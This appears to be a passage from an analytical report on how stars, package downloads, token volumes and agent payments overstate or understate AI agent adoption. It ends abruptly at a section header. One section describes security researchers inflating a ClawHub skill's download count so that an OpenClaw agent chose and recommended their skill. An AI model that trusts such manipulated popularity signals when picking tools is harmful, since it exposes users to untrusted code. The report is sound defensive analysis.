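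The best argument that most of OpenClaw's stars are genuine is how many it has. Faking all 394,500 would take one account per star, and StarScout found 301,000 accounts in all the suspected fake-star campaigns over five and a half years. Sellers of fake stars may have more accounts by now, but it is hard to believe that most of OpenClaw's stars are fake. A few tens of thousands could have been bought, and no public evidence settles whether any were. GitHub could check, because it has IP addresses that outsiders can't see.

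### Sincere stars from people who never ran it

Even without fake stars, a project's count would include stars from people who read about it, starred it and moved on. AutoGPT is the clearest case. It gained 111,967 stars in one month, after social media demonstrations appeared to show it researching and writing code by itself. In practice it often got stuck in loops that used up users' paid credits, and interest faded within months. AutoGPT would still have about 152,000 stars if all those flagged by Zhang and colleagues were deleted.

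Zhang and colleagues prefer to count code contributors per 1,000 stars. AutoGPT has about 9, and LangChain, a library for building AI applications, has 41. OpenClaw has about 6, based on Trendshift's count of 2,390 contributors. This lower ratio doesn't mean that OpenClaw is used less than AutoGPT, because OpenClaw appeals to people who will never write code, whereas LangChain's users are programmers who can fix problems they run into.

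*ASTELD* contrasts OpenClaw, which has over 360,000 stars but no customers among the 500 largest American companies, with LangGraph, an agent framework that has about 30,000 stars and runs in production at 400 companies. This shows that stars are a poor guide to business use. But OpenClaw is a personal agent, so its lack of large corporate customers is weak evidence of how many individuals run it.

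Stars can also understate use, since people can install a program without starring it. *ASTELD* cites public reports of about 500,000 copies of OpenClaw reachable from the internet in late March, when the project had fewer than 360,000 stars. That figure is second-hand and covers copies rather than operators. If it is roughly right, though, OpenClaw had more running copies than stars.

The slowdown in stars does not mean that people were leaving, because work on OpenClaw continued long after most of the people who were going to star it had done so. *After the Party* (2026) shows monthly commits to OpenClaw's code rising from 2,151 in December to a peak of 16,832 in May, by which time new stars had slowed to a few hundred a day. In the two months to mid-November, the project gained about 80 stars a day while its maintainers accepted about 520 sets of code changes a day. Agents may have written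 many of those changes, so they are not a count of developers.

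## Download counts for agent software

Developers publish most open-source agents as packages on public registries, online libraries from which one command installs a program. The two largest for agent software are npm, which serves JavaScript programs, and the Python Package Index (PyPI). Both publish download counts. These look like better evidence of use than stars, which anyone can give without installing the project, but they include downloads that no person requested.

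### What a registry records

npm adds one to a package's count each time its servers finish sending the package's file. In npm's *numeric precision matters*, the registry's staff call the method "naïve by design". The count includes build servers, which reassemble and test a program after every change. It also includes mirrors, which keep copies of the registry elsewhere, and robots that download every package to analyse it. The staff recommend reading the figures as "directional indicators" of popularity and warn that they are not numbers of users.

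npm's download count also misses installs. npm keeps a local copy of whatever a machine has installed, so reinstalling the same version there usually doesn't increase the count. A company whose 5,000 employees install from an internal mirror may add one download per version.

Build servers can inflate or depress download counts. Suppose 20 programmers each submit ten changes a day, and each change starts five test jobs that install a coding agent. That is 1,000 installs a day, or 5,000 in a working week. If each job runs on its own temporary virtual machine, npm records all 5,000. If the jobs share a permanent machine that keeps a copy of each version, the same work produces one recorded download per new version, perhaps five that week. If agents also start submitting changes, the number of builds rises without any programmers joining the team.

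PyPI's public log records the program behind each request, so an analyst can remove the known mirrors. This misses some automated downloads, such as those from Shen and colleagues' script, which the log counted as human.

### Codex's 130-million-download week

Codex, OpenAI's coding agent, had 130.5 million npm downloads in one week of spring 2026. Amplifying's *npm downloads*, a tracker of coding agents, puts Codex's normal rate at about 6 million a week. Daily downloads, previously about 1 million, were between 13 and 46 million from 30 April to 6 May, then dropped straight back.

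*Codex at Four Million* (Vaughan, 2026) quotes an announcement of 28 April that more than 4 million people used Codex every week. Each of them would have had to install the program about 32 times in seven days to account for the spike in downloads. Amplifying attributes the spike to automated traffic around a release, perhaps because another package had started to fetch Codex as one of its components. This is a good guess based on the shape of the curve, but nobody appears to have traced the source.

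Amplifying uses a four-week average to keep such spikes out of its headline figures, but a spike inflates the average until it leaves the window. For example, three weeks of 6 million downloads and one of 130.5 million have an average of about 37 million and a median of 6 million. In the October 2026 edition, Codex's four-week average was 16.7 million and its latest week was 4 million, so the other three weeks must have averaged about 21 million, more than three times the normal rate.

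In the same edition, all 12 of the agents' npm counts for the latest week were below their four-week averages, most of them far below. A gap in that week's data is a more likely cause than a dozen competing products losing users at once. Comparing unrelated packages is an easy way to find such faults.

### Fifty thousand downloads from publishing new versions

Mirrors and security scanners fetch each new version of a package soon after it appears, so a developer can collect downloads without having any users by publishing often. *Download pumping*, a report by the security company Tenable, describes attackers who did this with a malicious npm package called ambar-src. They uploaded 428 harmless versions in two hours, and the count had passed 30,000 by the time they added malicious code three days later. It ended at around 50,000, from 724 versions. A developer who checked the package would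 have seen what looked like a popular project with a long release history.

The 50,000 figure is not a count of victims either, because most of those downloads came before the harmful code existed and nearly all were automated.

Tenable then published its own test packages, which drew between 136 and 158 downloads per version. The packages with scripts that run on installation, which scanners have more reason to inspect, drew the most. The attackers' package averaged about 69 per version. Tenable doesn't explain the difference, but scanners may skip versions published seconds apart.

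Honest projects get these downloads too. At the lowest of Tenable's test rates, a coding agent that published a release every day would get about 950 downloads a week even if nobody used it. That is tiny compared with the millions recorded for Codex, but Codebuff, one of the smaller agents in Amplifying's table, averaged only about 1,100 a week in October. People may well be using Codebuff, but its count is too low to prove it. Dividing a package's downloads by its number of versions is a useful first test, and a result near 100 is not evidence of users.

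Repeatedly downloading a package also still inflates its count. Tenable raised a test package's count to 17,000 in about an hour from an office laptop. In 2021, a developer drove an unused package to nearly a million downloads in a week.

### Two experiments on ClawHub

ClawHub is the public store of add-ons, called skills, for OpenClaw. A skill is mostly a page of written instructions that teaches the agent a task, such as managing a calendar. At the time of the experiments, ClawHub showed each skill's download count prominently, and a higher count moved a skill up the search results.

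In January 2026 Jamieson O'Reilly, founder of the security firm Dvuln, published a skill called "What Would Elon Do" and inflated its download count by about 4,000. The skill did no harm. According to 404 Media's *Silicon Valley’s Favorite New AI Agent Has Serious Security Flaws*, it displayed a message telling users they had been hacked. Real installations followed, and The Stack reports that developers in seven countries had downloaded the skill before O'Reilly ended the experiment.

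In March the security company Silverfort ran a larger test. Its researchers published a skill for Microsoft Outlook that, when run, reported the user's name and network domain. Silverfort's *Hijacking trust* describes how they requested more than 20,000 false downloads, which took the skill to the top of its category within minutes. Over the next six days it ran about 3,900 times, in more than 50 cities and at several publicly traded companies. When the team asked an OpenClaw agent to choose a skill for email and calendars, it picked theirs and cited the skill's high score, which the download count had helped to raise. Silverfort reported the flaw on 16 March, and OpenClaw's developers fixed it within 24 hours.

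The 3,900 figure is the number of runs, not the number of users. A skill that handles email could run many times a day for one person, so the number of people affected may have been a few hundred. Silverfort had usernames and could have counted the people affected, but it published only the number of runs.

These results seem to conflict with the experiment in which Shen and colleagues raised PyPI counts and found no effect on later downloads, but they added only about 80 downloads to the typical package. Silverfort requested about 250 times as many, in a store that ranked skills by download count. Silverfort had no comparison group, so some of the runs might have happened without the false downloads, though few people would have found a new skill at the bottom of the list.

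The false downloads barely affect the total for the store. *After the Party* found 65,175 skills on ClawHub on 22 June, with 62.3 million downloads in all, and the two experiments account for about 0.04% of those downloads. But the ranking of skills can still be easy to rig, particularly when the median skill has only 515 downloads.

Download counts do not show which skills will last. *After the Party* found that skills with more downloads in June were more likely to still be in the store three weeks later, but the relationship reversed once the study adjusted for how long each skill had been listed. Older skills have had more time to accumulate downloads, so the difference in total downloads between a skill listed in March and one listed in June mostly reflects the extra three months.

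### Claude Code and the change of installer

Weekly npm downloads of Anthropic's Claude Code fell from about 13 million to about 8 million in late April 2026. Amplifying describes them as having "halved", though the fall was about 38%. It attributes the drop to installs moving off npm rather than users leaving, because Anthropic had begun recommending native installers, which deliver the program through Anthropic's own site or an operating system's package manager.

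The explanation is plausible, but the dates don't quite fit, because Anthropic had begun steering people away from npm three months earlier. NewReleases' *github anthropics/claude-code v2.1.15* lists a notice discouraging npm installation. On 25 January, *Migrating Claude Code from npm Global Install to Native Install* (Shigeoka, 2026) quoted the message that Claude Code "has switched from npm to native installer".

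From version 2.1.113, which Anthropic's *Changelog* (2026) dates to 17 April, the npm package delivered the same native program as the separate installer. Anthropic (2026) told npm users that their install command would stay the same, and nothing in the release required them to leave npm.

Updates may explain how a gradual move from npm to the native installer could produce a large drop in npm downloads. Copies installed through npm also update through npm, and each update is another download. Native copies update themselves in the background without npm, according to Anthropic's setup guide. Anthropic's release notes for 13–17 April cover versions 2.1.105 to 2.1.113, so an npm copy that took every release could have added up to nine downloads that week. At that rate, about 560,000 people switching installer would account for the whole fall of 5 million. A week with fewer releases would also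 lower the count, even if nobody switched.

Amplifying has no figures for native installs, so its claim that use held steady is an inference. Later npm figures partly support it. Amplifying's June edition shows Claude Code back at 11.8 million downloads a week, and by October the peak had risen to 22.6 million. If npm handles a shrinking share of installs, total installs must have grown even faster than npm downloads. But a burst of automated downloads like the one that hit Codex would produce the same rise in the npm figures.

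Since the change, the npm package has fetched the program itself from a companion package, and there is a separate companion for each type of computer. Anyone who adds the companions' downloads to the main package's will count most installs twice.

npm also misses installs of other agents. Google is moving Gemini CLI users to a successor, Antigravity, whose installer npm doesn't record. The fall in Gemini CLI's four-week average, from 673,000 in June to 290,000 in October, is therefore weak evidence of how many people use Google's agents. Amplifying lists the Gemini CLI package's figures beside both products, so adding up the column counts them twice. Many users install the coding agent Cline as an extension to their code editor, and npm doesn't record those installs either.

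### What 177,000 tools can reveal about use

Stein's study for the UK AI Security Institute used downloads to estimate what agents do. It relied on the Model Context Protocol (MCP), an open standard that Anthropic released in November 2024 for connecting agents to outside services. Developers write small programs called MCP servers, each offering one or more tools that any agent supporting the protocol can use. A calendar server might offer one tool that lists appointments and another that creates them.

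Stein searched GitHub and an MCP directory called Smithery and found 73,338 candidate MCP servers. After removing duplicates, projects without a star, unrelated code and servers with no clearly described tools, Stein had 19,388 servers offering 177,436 tools. A language model then sorted the tools into three types. Perception tools read data, reasoning tools analyse or plan, and action tools change something outside the agent, such as a file or a bank balance. Human judges who sorted samples of the tools agreed with the model 81% of the time.

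Download figures exist for only 3,854 of the servers, about a fifth, and for servers rather than individual tools. Stein therefore assumes that each download of a server represents one use of every tool on it. For server s with D downloads and n tools, of which a are action tools, the action share is

action share = Σ(D × a) / Σ(D × n), summed over all servers.

Counting every tool once per server download overweights servers with many tools. An agent that installs a 20-tool server to use one tool counts as using all 20. Suppose one server offers a single search tool and has 1,000 downloads, while another offers 20 tools, 15 of them for actions, and has 100 downloads. The action share is (100 × 15) / (1,000 × 1 + 100 × 20), or 50%, although the second server has 9% of the downloads. Splitting each download evenly among a server's tools would give an action share of about 7%.

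| Type of tool | Share of published tools | Share weighted by downloads |
|---|---|---|
| Perception | 50.6% | 31.7% |
| Reasoning | 13.4% | 3.3% |
| Action | 36.0% | 64.8% |

Stein's main finding is that action tools rose from 27% of download-weighted use in November 2024 to 65% in February 2026, mostly because of tools that let an agent operate a web browser or a whole computer. In the last 13 months of that period, monthly downloads of all the servers grew from about 80,000 to 14 million.

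If automated downloads from builds and mirrors multiply every server's count by the same factor, they inflate the growth from 80,000 to 14 million but don't change each tool type's share. The shares change only if automated downloads favour one type of tool.

There is reason to think download counts favour action tools. Thirteen servers, the top 1%, account for 79.3% of the npm downloads in the study, so a few popular servers largely decide the result. One of these is Microsoft's Playwright server, which lets agents control a browser. Stein's example of a typical recorded download is somebody adding that server to a coding agent on a new virtual machine. A team that starts thousands of such machines a week would add thousands of downloads, and each would count towards every Playwright tool even if no agent ever opened a browser.

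As the share of downloads going to action tools rose from 27% to 65%, the ratio of action-tool downloads to other downloads rose roughly fivefold, from 0.37 to 1.86. For noise to have produced the whole rise, downloads per real use would have had to grow by a factor five times as large for action tools as for other tools. If the factor were twice as large, the true share in February 2026 would be about 48%. The shift toward action tools is therefore probably real, but the 65% could easily be ten or fifteen points too high.

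The starting figure of 27% is also uncertain because it comes from the protocol's first month, when few people had downloaded anything. Stein also recorded each older server's tools only once, in October 2025, and applied that list to all earlier months. A server that began by reading files and later learned to edit them therefore counts as an editing server from its first day. If many servers developed that way, the early action share was below 27% and the real rise was steeper.

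For perception tools, the greater risk is undercounting, because Stein's counts leave out remote servers and built-in connections such as Claude's calendar link. Smithery's usage figures include remote servers, so they provide a partial check. IT tools made up 90% of the registry downloads but about 80% of uses on Smithery, while the share for scientific research and technical analysis was several times larger on Smithery than in the downloads. Many of the research and analysis tools presumably search for and retrieve information, so downloads probably understate the use of perception tools.

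The reasoning share, at 3.3%, is too small to rely on, because the language model could have doubled or halved it by putting one popular server in the wrong category. Downloads may also greatly understate how often agents use reasoning tools such as scratchpads, since a tool installed once may run at every step of a task.

The automatic downloads that follow each release are a particular problem for small servers. If all 3,854 servers had published ten versions and each version drew 135 automatic downloads, these would add up to 5.2 million, or 7% of the 78 million in the study. That is a modest error in the total, but automatic downloads could make up an obscure server's entire count.

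The breakdown by location is probably the weakest of Stein's results. About half the PyPI downloads came from the United States, 5% from China and 5% from Singapore. The log records the internet address of the machine that made the request, so when a German company runs its tests in an American data centre, the downloads count as American. Singapore's many data centres may likewise explain why a city of about six million people has the same share as China.

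Stein acknowledges most of these gaps and warns that the data may mainly show which tools developers are trying out, rather than which tools are in routine use. An installation also doesn't show that an agent ever called the tool.

### Long trends within one channel

In *How Reliable Are FOSS Popularity Metrics?* (2025), Swierzy, Pohl and colleagues at the University of Bonn compare the effort needed to fake different measures of a project's popularity, and rank downloads among the easier ones. They found no sign that npm limits how many downloads it counts from one internet address, a safeguard they think would put little burden on the registry. They judge long histories the hardest to fake. Somebody can buy or script a spike in an afternoon, but keeping up a believable pattern for a year takes a lot of work, and few people have a reason to do it.

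Long-term download trends are useful only if the channel stays the same. Pi, an open-source coding agent that people install mainly through npm, averaged 1.3 million downloads a week in the June edition of Amplifying's table and 4 million in October. The package and the main way of installing it were the same on both dates, so demand for installs very likely grew, even if some of the growth came from automated builds. The figures for OpenCode, another coding agent, were 1.6 million in June and 2.8 million in October, but they are not comparable because the October figure includes a second package that the June figure left out.

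Checking downloads against another measure helps if that measure is sound. *ADK Arena* used the number of projects that depend on a framework, which can also be inflated, although it seems harder to fake because somebody has to write those projects. Swierzy and colleagues found 71,710 spam packages on npm, created to exploit a scheme that paid developers according to how many other packages depended on theirs. Of the 1,000 packages with the most direct dependents, 532 were spam. Their low download counts revealed them, as some had thousands of dependents but fewer than ten downloads a week.

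Even a clean download trend measures installs, which can grow faster than users. Between late April and early June, Codex's weekly downloads rose about 70%, from about 6 million to a four-week average of 10.3 million. Its weekly users rose roughly 25%, from more than 4 million to more than 5 million, according to Constellation Research's *OpenAI touts broadening Codex usage with 5 million weekly active users* (2026). The comparison is rough because OpenAI's user figures are rounded and include people who never installed Codex through npm. Still, a forecaster who used downloads to estimate user growth would have overstated it nearly threefold.

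Regulators can use the same data with less risk, because they need to know where to look before they need an exact number. Stein recommends using tool downloads for early scanning, then interviewing companies and getting usage data from the firms that run the agents. A sustained rise in downloads of a tool that moves money is reason enough to contact the company behind it.

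## Token volumes and employees who inflate them

Unlike downloads, which anyone can generate for free, tokens cost money. Most agents reach a language model through an API, an interface that lets one program send requests to another. The model's provider counts the tokens in each request and reply and bills for both, so customers have a reason to challenge overcounts and providers have a reason to catch undercounts. Fortune (2026) reported that Liu Liehong, head of China's National Data Administration, has called the token "the settlement unit linking technological supply with commercial demand".

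Token counts can be accurate and still be a poor measure of adoption. They show how much text a model processed, but not whether anyone wanted the result, and the employee who runs up the bill usually doesn't pay it. Two agents can also use very different numbers of tokens to do the same job.

### Meta's leaderboard

In spring 2026 the technology press began writing about "tokenmaxxing", using as many tokens as possible in order to look productive. The best-known case is Meta, where an employee built a leaderboard named Claudeonomics, after Anthropic's Claude models. Munis (2026), in *A Meta employee created a dashboard so coworkers can compete*, reports that it covered more than 85,000 employees, listed the top 250 and gave out titles such as "Token Legend". In 30 days the total passed 60 trillion tokens, or about 700 million per employee. The top user accounted for 281 billion, an average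 of 108,000 tokens a second. The top user on OpenAI's leaderboard used 210 billion tokens in one week in March.

Some Meta employees left agents running for hours to raise their token totals, according to The Decoder's *Meta employees compete for token consumption on an internal AI leaderboard*. Meta engineers told Gergely, in the programming newsletter *The Pulse*, that many colleagues ran an internal agent similar to OpenClaw but produced little with it. They said the people at the top of the leaderboard were producing throwaway work, which anyone could see from their logged prompts.

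The Information first reported the story on 6 April, and the leaderboard was taken down two days later. According to its closing message, this was because its data had been shared outside the company. Meta told Fortune that the employee had taken it down voluntarily, while Gergely says Meta abolished it after a backlash. Meta kept a separate, official token dashboard for its software engineers.

Nobody has published an estimate of how much of the 60 trillion was padding. The cost is also uncertain. Gergely puts it at $900 million at Anthropic's list prices, which implies $15 per million tokens. He guesses that discounts could bring it down to something over $100 million. Munis prices the top user's tokens at $1.4 million, using a rate of $5 per million. At that rate, the company's total would be about $300 million.

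The top user accounted for only 0.5% of the total, so deleting a few extreme accounts would barely change it. Padding by ordinary employees may matter more. An engineer at Microsoft, which also has a token leaderboard, told Gergely about asking an AI questions that the documentation already answered, and having it build features only to throw them away. The engineer did this to avoid appearing to use too little AI, not to top the board. At Salesforce, a desktop widget showed staff a minimum expected spend of $100 a month on Claude Code and $70 on Cursor, another coding tool. Many developers looked up their colleagues' spending and aimed slightly above the average. This padding is hard to spot in the data because it looks like steady, widespread adoption.

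### Amazon's leaderboard

On 12 May, the Financial Times reported that some Amazon employees were giving AI agents needless tasks to raise their token counts. They created the agents with MeshClaw, an in-house tool whose agents can sort email, work in apps such as Slack and trigger code deployments. Amazon wanted more than 80% of its developers to use AI every week and had begun tracking tokens on internal leaderboards, according to The Decoder's *"Tokenmaxxing" spreads at Amazon as employees game internal AI leaderboards*.

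Amazon had told staff that token counts would not affect performance reviews, but one employee told the Financial Times, "Managers are looking at it." NeuronFeed's *Amazon employees tokenmaxxing to hit AI usage targets on internal leaderboards* notes that Amazon then limited team-wide statistics to each employee and their manager. The managers employees were worried about could therefore still see the numbers.

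Amazon closed the KiroRank leaderboard on 29 May, the Miami Herald reports. Dave Treadwell, a senior vice president, told staff, "Please don't use AI just for the sake of using AI." Amazon said that a group of employees had built the board to raise awareness and that it was never an approved tool. heise's *Too much tokenmaxxing?* reports that Amazon now uses "normalised deployments", which are meant to measure how regularly developers use AI for meaningful code. This measure should be harder to inflate than token counts, but MeshClaw agents can trigger deployments too.

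The incentives had some justification. In Roytburg (2026), *‘That doesn’t sound very healthy’*, Gil Luria, an analyst at the brokerage D.A. Davidson, called Amazon's situation unhealthy but said that most people won't change how they work without a push. Meta's technology chief, Andrew Bosworth, says his best engineer spends the equivalent of his salary on tokens and is five to ten times more productive for it. The Decoder points out that nobody has published hard numbers to support such claims.

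Shopify still tracks token use but no longer treats it as a contest. The company renamed its token leaderboard a "usage dashboard", and its head of engineering asks the biggest spenders what they are building. The count becomes more useful when employees win nothing for a high number, as Campbell's law would predict.

### Why an agent's tokens grow faster than its work

Token counts also rise with nobody trying to raise them. A language model keeps no memory between requests, so at each step the agent has to send the history of the task again, including its instructions, the files it has read and the results of every tool it has used. If the first request has S tokens and each step adds a more, the input over n steps is

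total input = nS + a × n(n − 1) / 2

If an agent starts with 10,000 tokens, adds 2,000 per step, and rereads everything at each step, a 10-step task uses 100,000 + 90,000 = 190,000 input tokens. A 50-step task uses 500,000 + 2,450,000 = 2.95 million, more than 15 times as many tokens for five times as many steps.

The count therefore depends on how people organise the work. Five separate 10-step sessions use 950,000 tokens, a third as many as one 50-step session. An agent that trims its history to at most 30,000 tokens would use about 1.4 million for the 50 steps.

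A count of API calls avoids the squared term, because 50 steps make 50 calls however long the history gets, but it still records 50 calls for one task. TechNode's *China's daily AI token calls reach 140 trillion* (2026) links the rise in China's token use to agents because one instruction can set off several model calls. The 140 trillion in that headline is a number of tokens, not requests, because the Chinese term that news reports translate as "token calls" refers to a number of tokens.

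### Cached text, hidden reasoning, retries and prices

Most of the text an agent sends repeats earlier text. In the 50-step example, only 108,000 of the 2.95 million tokens (4%) are new. Providers keep recently processed text in a cache and charge much less to reuse it, but cached tokens often count as much as new ones in the total.

burnboard (2026), a public token leaderboard run by an AI agent, shows how lopsided a real log can be. Its only entry, from the agent's own machine, is 20.9 billion Claude Code tokens over 83 days. Text read from the cache made up 96.7% of them and the model's output 0.4%. One machine proves little by itself, but the cached share is almost exactly what the arithmetic predicts for long tasks. A first attempt at a counter for Codex was off by a factor of 7.9, so the site left Codex out.

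Tencent's prices for its Hy4 flash model illustrate how much caching can lower a bill. According to 东方财富网's *是美国的11.9倍！中国AI大模型周调用量环比增近50%* (2026), a million tokens cost 0.5 yuan as new input, 2 yuan as output and 0.02 yuan from the cache. At those rates the burnboard log would cost about 880 yuan, compared with 10,600 yuan without caching. Cached text is 97% of the log's tokens but would be less than half of the bill.

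Many models also write out their reasoning before they answer. The user may never see this text, but it counts as output. A 300-token answer that follows 2,700 tokens of reasoning counts as 3,000 tokens, ten times as many as the answer alone. The reasoning may well improve the answer, but switching to a reasoning model raises the token count even if the same people ask the same questions.

Failed steps count toward token volume just as successful ones do. If the agent in the example had to repeat its last command, the extra step would send another 110,000 tokens, more than half of what the whole 10-step task used. Agents can also get stuck and keep running. Shopify cuts off an employee's access when spending spikes within a day, and Gergely reports that this has caught runaway agents as well as bugs in the company's own systems.

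Falling prices increase token counts too. If the price drops by three-quarters, a firm with a fixed budget can buy four times as many tokens, and it may spend them on letting agents read more files or try several solutions at once. In the identity R = c × d × A + X, everything described in this part raises d, the number of units per operator, while needless tasks add to X. A token total can therefore grow tenfold with the same number of operators, all using agents honestly.

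### Google's totals

Google publishes two token figures that are easy to confuse. The larger one is a monthly total "across all our surfaces", according to Google's remarks on its third-quarter 2025 results. It rose from 980 trillion in July 2025 to 1.3 quadrillion that autumn, and PC Gamer's *AI Mode has been a revelation, our biggest upgrade to Search ever* reports a later figure of over 3.2 quadrillion. It includes consumer products such as Search, so anyone shown an AI summary above their search results adds to it without choosing to use AI. The Decoder's *Google boasts 1.3 quadrillion tokens each month* argues that the total mostly reflects computing effort.

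The smaller figure covers customers' use of Google's own models through the API. *Gemini app gains 350m users in a year to pass 1bn* (Rijo, 2026) lists it by quarter: 7 billion tokens a minute in the third quarter of 2025, then more than 10 billion, 16 billion, 22 billion, and nearly 32 billion in the third quarter of 2026. This series is closer to agent use than the headline total is, though it also includes chatbots, translation and anything else developers build. Seven billion a minute is about 300 trillion a month, so in autumn 2025 the API accounted for less than a quarter of Google's headline total.

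Unit conversions can also introduce errors. Tunguz, an investor, converts 10 billion tokens a minute into an "annualized run rate" of over 430 trillion. That is the total for one month, and a year's would be about 5.2 quadrillion.

Google reports these numbers to investors, who want to know whether its spending on data centres, which PC Gamer puts at about $180 to $190 billion, is meeting demand. In the *Q2 2026 earnings call* (Pichai, 2026), the chief executive presents token growth and a shortage of computing capacity as signs of rapid adoption. The figures are good evidence of demand for computing, but they don't show how many people or agents are behind it. The results for the third quarter of 2026 gave no number of paying AI subscribers.

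### China's daily figure

Zhu's *China's Daily Token Usage Jumps 40% in Three Months* reports an announcement by Liu, of China's National Data Administration, that the country's daily token use had passed 140 trillion in March 2026, up from 100 trillion at the end of 2025 and 100 billion at the start of 2024. The agency's total for all of 2025 was 21.1 quadrillion, according to CnTechPost's *China's 2025 AI token usage hits 21.1 quadrillion amid exponential growth* (2026). Liu regards token use as a key indicator of the AI industry's ability to create value, so the number is partly a measure of industrial policy.

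Two figures for China's average daily token use in June 2026 differ by a factor of almost three. TechNode gives more than 500 trillion, a figure the state broadcaster was still using in mid-November, as 第一财经's *我国日均词元调用量已突破500万亿* (2026) shows. A research institute under the industry ministry gives more than 175 trillion, in a report covered by IT之家's *工信部赛迪研究院：我国人工智能推理数据量首超训练数据量，截至6月日均词元调用量超175万亿* (2026). Although "more than 175 trillion" could literally include 500 trillion, the institute also describes the rise since early 2024 as more than a thousandfold, which fits 175 trillion, while 500 trillion would be a five-thousandfold rise.

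The lower number also fits the trend better. Growth from 140 to 175 trillion would be 25% in three months, after 40% in the previous three. Growth to 500 trillion would mean use had more than tripled in one quarter. That is possible if agents spread quickly, but a change in what the count covers could produce the same jump, so the change from the March figure to 500 trillion is not a reliable growth rate.

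It was already unclear in March what the national figure covered. CGTN (2026) reports that ByteDance's Doubao alone was using over 120 trillion tokens a day that month, which would leave at most about 20 trillion for all other models in the country. It seems more likely that the two figures count different things than that ByteDance was really that dominant. For example, ByteDance's figure may include use inside its own apps that the national figure leaves out. Common rules for counting tokens are still unfinished. In November Liu said the agency would improve the standards for metering and billing tokens, according to 每经网's *国家数据局：积极拓展词元服务应用场景 健全词元计量计费、质量测评等标准规范* (2026).

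China's official token total for March is a poor guide to how many people use AI. While Claudeonomics was running, Meta's 85,000 employees averaged about 2 trillion tokens a day, equal to 1.4% of that total.

### OpenRouter's rankings

OpenRouter is a marketplace that gives developers access to many companies' models through one API, and it publishes rankings of the models by tokens processed. The rankings probably help it attract developers who want to know what others use. Journalists use them to compare countries. 东方财富网 reports that Chinese models processed 165.94 trillion tokens on OpenRouter in the week of 23–29 November 2026, 11.9 times as many as the 13.94 trillion processed by American models. Yang discusses the four trends behind an earlier Chinese lead, in March, in *How China overtook the US in AI token usage*.

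The 11.9 ratio covers only the nine models on the published list. OpenRouter's total for the week was 252 trillion tokens, including about 72 trillion from models that the comparison doesn't assign to either country. If all of those models were American, the ratio would be 1.9.

The article also describes the 252 trillion tokens as a global total, but the figure covers only traffic through one marketplace, OpenRouter. Google's API alone processes about 320 trillion tokens a week at the rate it reported in October. That is 23 times the ranking's total for all American models, probably because most customers buy from American providers directly. OpenRouter's data may be a fair guide to what developers choose when they shop around for cheap models, but it doesn't show the two countries' shares of world use.

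The low price of cached text also makes it cheap to buy a place in the rankings. The model in ninth place had 4.37 trillion tokens. At Tencent's cached rate, that many would cost about 87,000 yuan, plus a little for new text and output. Doing this with a free model would cost even less, and one from Nvidia was on the list the week before. It is unknown whether anyone has bought a place this way.

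The table sets the totals side by side, converted to tokens per day.

| What the figure covers | Date | Tokens per day | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| All Google products | 2026 | over 107 trillion | PC Gamer |
| Google's models through its API | Third quarter of 2026 | 46 trillion | Rijo |
| China, official figure | March 2026 | over 140 trillion | Zhu |
| China, ministry institute | June 2026 | over 175 trillion | IT之家 |
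| China, state broadcaster | June 2026 | over 500 trillion | TechNode |
| OpenRouter | 23–29 November 2026 | 36 trillion | 东方财富网 |

These rows can't be added up, because a request to a Google model through OpenRouter could appear in three of them. They also all leave out tokens from models that people run on their own computers. Google's open Gemma models, which are small enough to run this way, have had over 900 million downloads, according to Pichai.

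### Better denominators

Spending is a better measure than tokens because prices already discount cached text. But developers can pad spending too, as they did at Salesforce, where targets were in dollars. Spending also understates growth when prices fall. The most informative spending is what a company keeps paying after somebody has questioned the bill. Uber used up its 2026 token budget in four months, and its president began to talk about weighing token costs against headcount. In *'You just hired a million bad employees'* (Lichtenberg, 2026), an unnamed executive estimated that token spending had gone from $20,000 in December to $1 million in July, and the firm had no plans to cut back. That increase could include a lot of waste, but a company that has seen the bill and is still willing to pay it is probably getting something for its money.

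Tokens per completed task can show whether token use grew because agents completed more tasks or because each task used more tokens. Suppose a firm's agents go from 1 trillion tokens a month to 4 trillion while the tasks they complete go from 10,000 to 20,000. Token use has quadrupled because the number of tasks has doubled and tokens per task have also doubled, from 100 million to 200 million. The measure is only as good as its definition of a completed task, because an employee who can invent needless prompts can also invent needless tasks. Scott Wu, head of the coding company Cognition, argues in *Cognition CEO says tech companies got ‘carried away’ with token leaderboards* (Rogelberg, 2026) that companies should judge employees on output. That works best if somebody other than the employee decides what counts, such as a customer whose complaint an agent has resolved.

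The number of distinct paying customers comes closest to a count of operators. Google publishes a similar figure. Pichai says over 2,000 enterprises each used more than 100 billion tokens in the year to July 2026, and nearly 500 cloud customers passed 1 trillion. Fixed thresholds get easier to pass as agents take on longer tasks, so the number of customers above them can rise even if Google gains no new ones. Meta's top user consumed almost three times the lower threshold in a month. A count of all paying customers, published with their median spend, would avoid this problem. It would still miss some operators, because a reseller such as OpenRouter can appear on a provider's books as one customer while serving thousands of developers.

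## Payments made by agents

A provider's customer list is private, but some agents now make payments on public blockchains, where anyone can read them. Most of the visible payments use x402, a protocol that lets software pay for a web resource as part of requesting it. The cryptocurrency exchange Coinbase introduced x402 in May 2025.

An agent can buy the text of a web page from the company Firecrawl for one cent a query. The agent sends its request, and Firecrawl's server replies with HTTP status code 402, "Payment Required", and a price. The agent then repeats the request with a signed authorisation to transfer one cent in USDC, a digital token pegged to the dollar. An intermediary called a facilitator, such as Coinbase, checks the signature, submits the transfer to the blockchain and pays the network fee. The server then sends the text.

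The blockchain shows the amount and time of each payment and the two wallets involved, but not who owns them. Creating a wallet is free, so one operator can look like hundreds, as on Moltbook.

### From $24 million to $1.6 million

On 7 March 2026 Bloomberg reported that AI agents had made $24 million in payments over 30 days, citing x402.org, the protocol's own site. Levine's *The honest number behind AI agent payments* gives roughly $3 million for the same period, based on blockchain data from the analytics firm Allium. Artemis, another analytics firm, arrived at $1.6 million after removing suspected wash trades, in which somebody buys from themselves, directly or through linked wallets, to create the appearance of trade. Levine, an investment partner at the venture capital firm a16z crypto, argues that companies such as Stripe and Google are betting on future growth, so a low figure today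 does not weaken the argument.

Wash trading explains little of the decline, since $21 million of the $22.4 million drop came before Artemis applied its filter. The most likely reason is an outdated number on x402.org. In June, Value The Markets' *Coinbase's x402 Protocol Reaches 100 Million Transactions in Record Time* still gave the site's 30-day total as $24.24 million from 72.41 million payments. At the end of July, *Half of x402's Transaction Volume Is Artificial* (Vaughn, 2026) gave it as $24 million from 75.41 million payments.

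Both are minor outlets, but blockchain records rule out the numbers for any month of 2026. In the university study *How Agentic Is Agentic Commerce?*, Ling, Zhou and colleagues (2026) counted only 25.3 million payments between January and 23 June on Base, the network that Coinbase started and that carries most x402 traffic, compared with 64.3 million in November 2025 alone. The site seems to have kept showing figures for a month in late 2025.

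### How Artemis flags a payment

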